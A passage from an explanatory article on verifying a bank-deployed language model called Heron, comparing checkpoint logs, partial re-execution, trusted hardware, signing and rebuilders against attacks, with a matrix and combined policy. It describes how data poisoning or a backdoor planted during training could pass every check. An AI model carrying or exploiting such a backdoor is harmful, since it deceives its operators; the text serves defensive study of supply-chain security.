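Rebuilding rarely works as a check on training. Even with the same code and data, graphics processors may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and these small differences can grow over millions of steps. Spoczynski and Melara also cite random processes and hardware-specific optimizations as causes of variation. A second run is costly, and a mismatch would not show whether anyone had tampered with either run.

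A laboratory can save checkpoints of the partly trained model at regular intervals and immediately publish each one's digest in a transparency log. It then cannot invent a different training history later without contradicting the log. But the digests alone don't show that honest training led from one checkpoint to the next.

Partial re-execution adds a test of that, in which an auditor picks some checkpoints, repeats the training from each one to the next, and compares the results. Suppose Heron's training has 1,000 such segments and the auditor repeats 20 at random, which takes about 2% of the original run's compute. The auditor has about an 88% chance of picking at least one tampered segment if the attacker altered 100 of them, but only a 2% chance if the attacker altered one.

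Small changes could pass as normal differences between runs, as with approximate matches for quantized files. A patient attacker could make one in every segment, and the changes might add up. The auditor also needs similar hardware and access to the training data, which many laboratories keep secret.

A third option is to train on trusted hardware, which could sign a statement of which program ran on which data, so that nobody would have to repeat the run to check it. A large model trains on many processors at once, so the protection would have to cover all of them and the connections between them.

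None of the three would expose poisoned data that the laboratory used unknowingly. Sharif cites research in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise language models of every size tested. Repeating the training faithfully would reproduce a backdoor planted through the data, and trusted hardware would correctly record the poisoned dataset as the one used.

The recent proposals give little evidence that these methods work at full scale. Sharif's chain links the training data directly to the finished weights, with no records of checkpoints in between. Spoczynski and Melara's hardware attestation depends on future equipment. For now, the bank's verification of Heron effectively starts with the laboratory's signature at the end of training.

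### Which design stops which failure?

The matrix shows whether each design, used alone, would stop the bank from loading an altered Heron. It assumes the bank requires the relevant record and, unless the design works differently, keeps the expected signers and digests in its allowlist. The stolen token lets a thief upload files but not sign them. The source code in the hijacked pipeline is clean. The stolen account belongs to one maintainer, who can change the source and start a release. "Limits" means the design stops only some forms of the attack.

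| Design | Stolen token | Hijacked pipeline | Stolen maintainer account | Reused name | Edited allowlist | Dishonest registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key outside the build | Stops | Limits | No | Stops | No | Old versions pass |
| Two-person source review, linked to provenance | Stops | No | Stops | Stops | No | Old versions pass |
| Two-person approval of releases and list changes | Stops | Limits | Limits | Stops | Stops | Old versions pass |
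| in-toto layout | Stops | Limits | Limits | Stops | No | Old versions pass |
| Separate store, signer and list of digests | Stops | Limits | Limits | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Independent rebuilders | Stops | Limits | No | Stops | No | Old versions pass |
| Summary attestation | Stops | Depends on the verifier's policy | Depends on the verifier's policy | Stops | No | Limits |
| Hardware attestation | Stops | No | No | Stops | No | Stops |

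Every design resists a stolen token or a reused name, because neither lets the attacker produce the laboratory's records. No design fully stops a hijacked pipeline. Rebuilders come closest because they can check the packaging by repeating it, but they cannot repeat the training. A dishonest registry can often get the bank to accept an older version of Heron, because that version's records are genuine, unless the bank checks for one exact digest.

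### A combined policy for Heron

The bank could combine several designs and put Heron into service only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Heron's digest is on the allowlist, and two people approved the entry.
2. The laboratory's training cluster signed the weights with a key that the packaging job cannot reach.
3. The configuration and chat template come from a source revision with a Source Level 4 attestation.
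4. Two of three independent rebuilders packaged the same files and got the same digest.
5. A verifier outside the team that runs the cluster signed a summary of conditions 2 to 4 for this name and digest in the past 24 hours.
6. The serving hardware reports that it loaded the approved files.

An attacker who steals a write token fails the first condition, as does one who registers the laboratory's old name. Someone who takes over one maintainer's account still needs a second reviewer's approval to change the template. If an attacker hijacks the packaging job and edits the template there, the rebuilders get a different digest. One person cannot add a bad model to the allowlist, and two who colluded would still need the laboratory's signature and the rebuilders' agreement.

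The policy requires the laboratory to publish enough for others to repeat the packaging, and the bank to have hardware that can report the digest of the weights. If the verifier is down for more than a day, the bank cannot start new copies of Heron. The bank could accept older summaries for a version already in production, but it would then take longer to notice that the verifier had withdrawn its approval.

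The policy still doesn't prevent an attack during training. Suppose an intruder plants a backdoor in Heron's weights on the training cluster just before the cluster signs them. The source code is clean, the rebuilders package the altered weights faithfully, and the hardware reports the expected digest. If the bank's tests don't include the backdoor's trigger, two honest reviewers will add the model to the allowlist, and the bank will run it with valid records.
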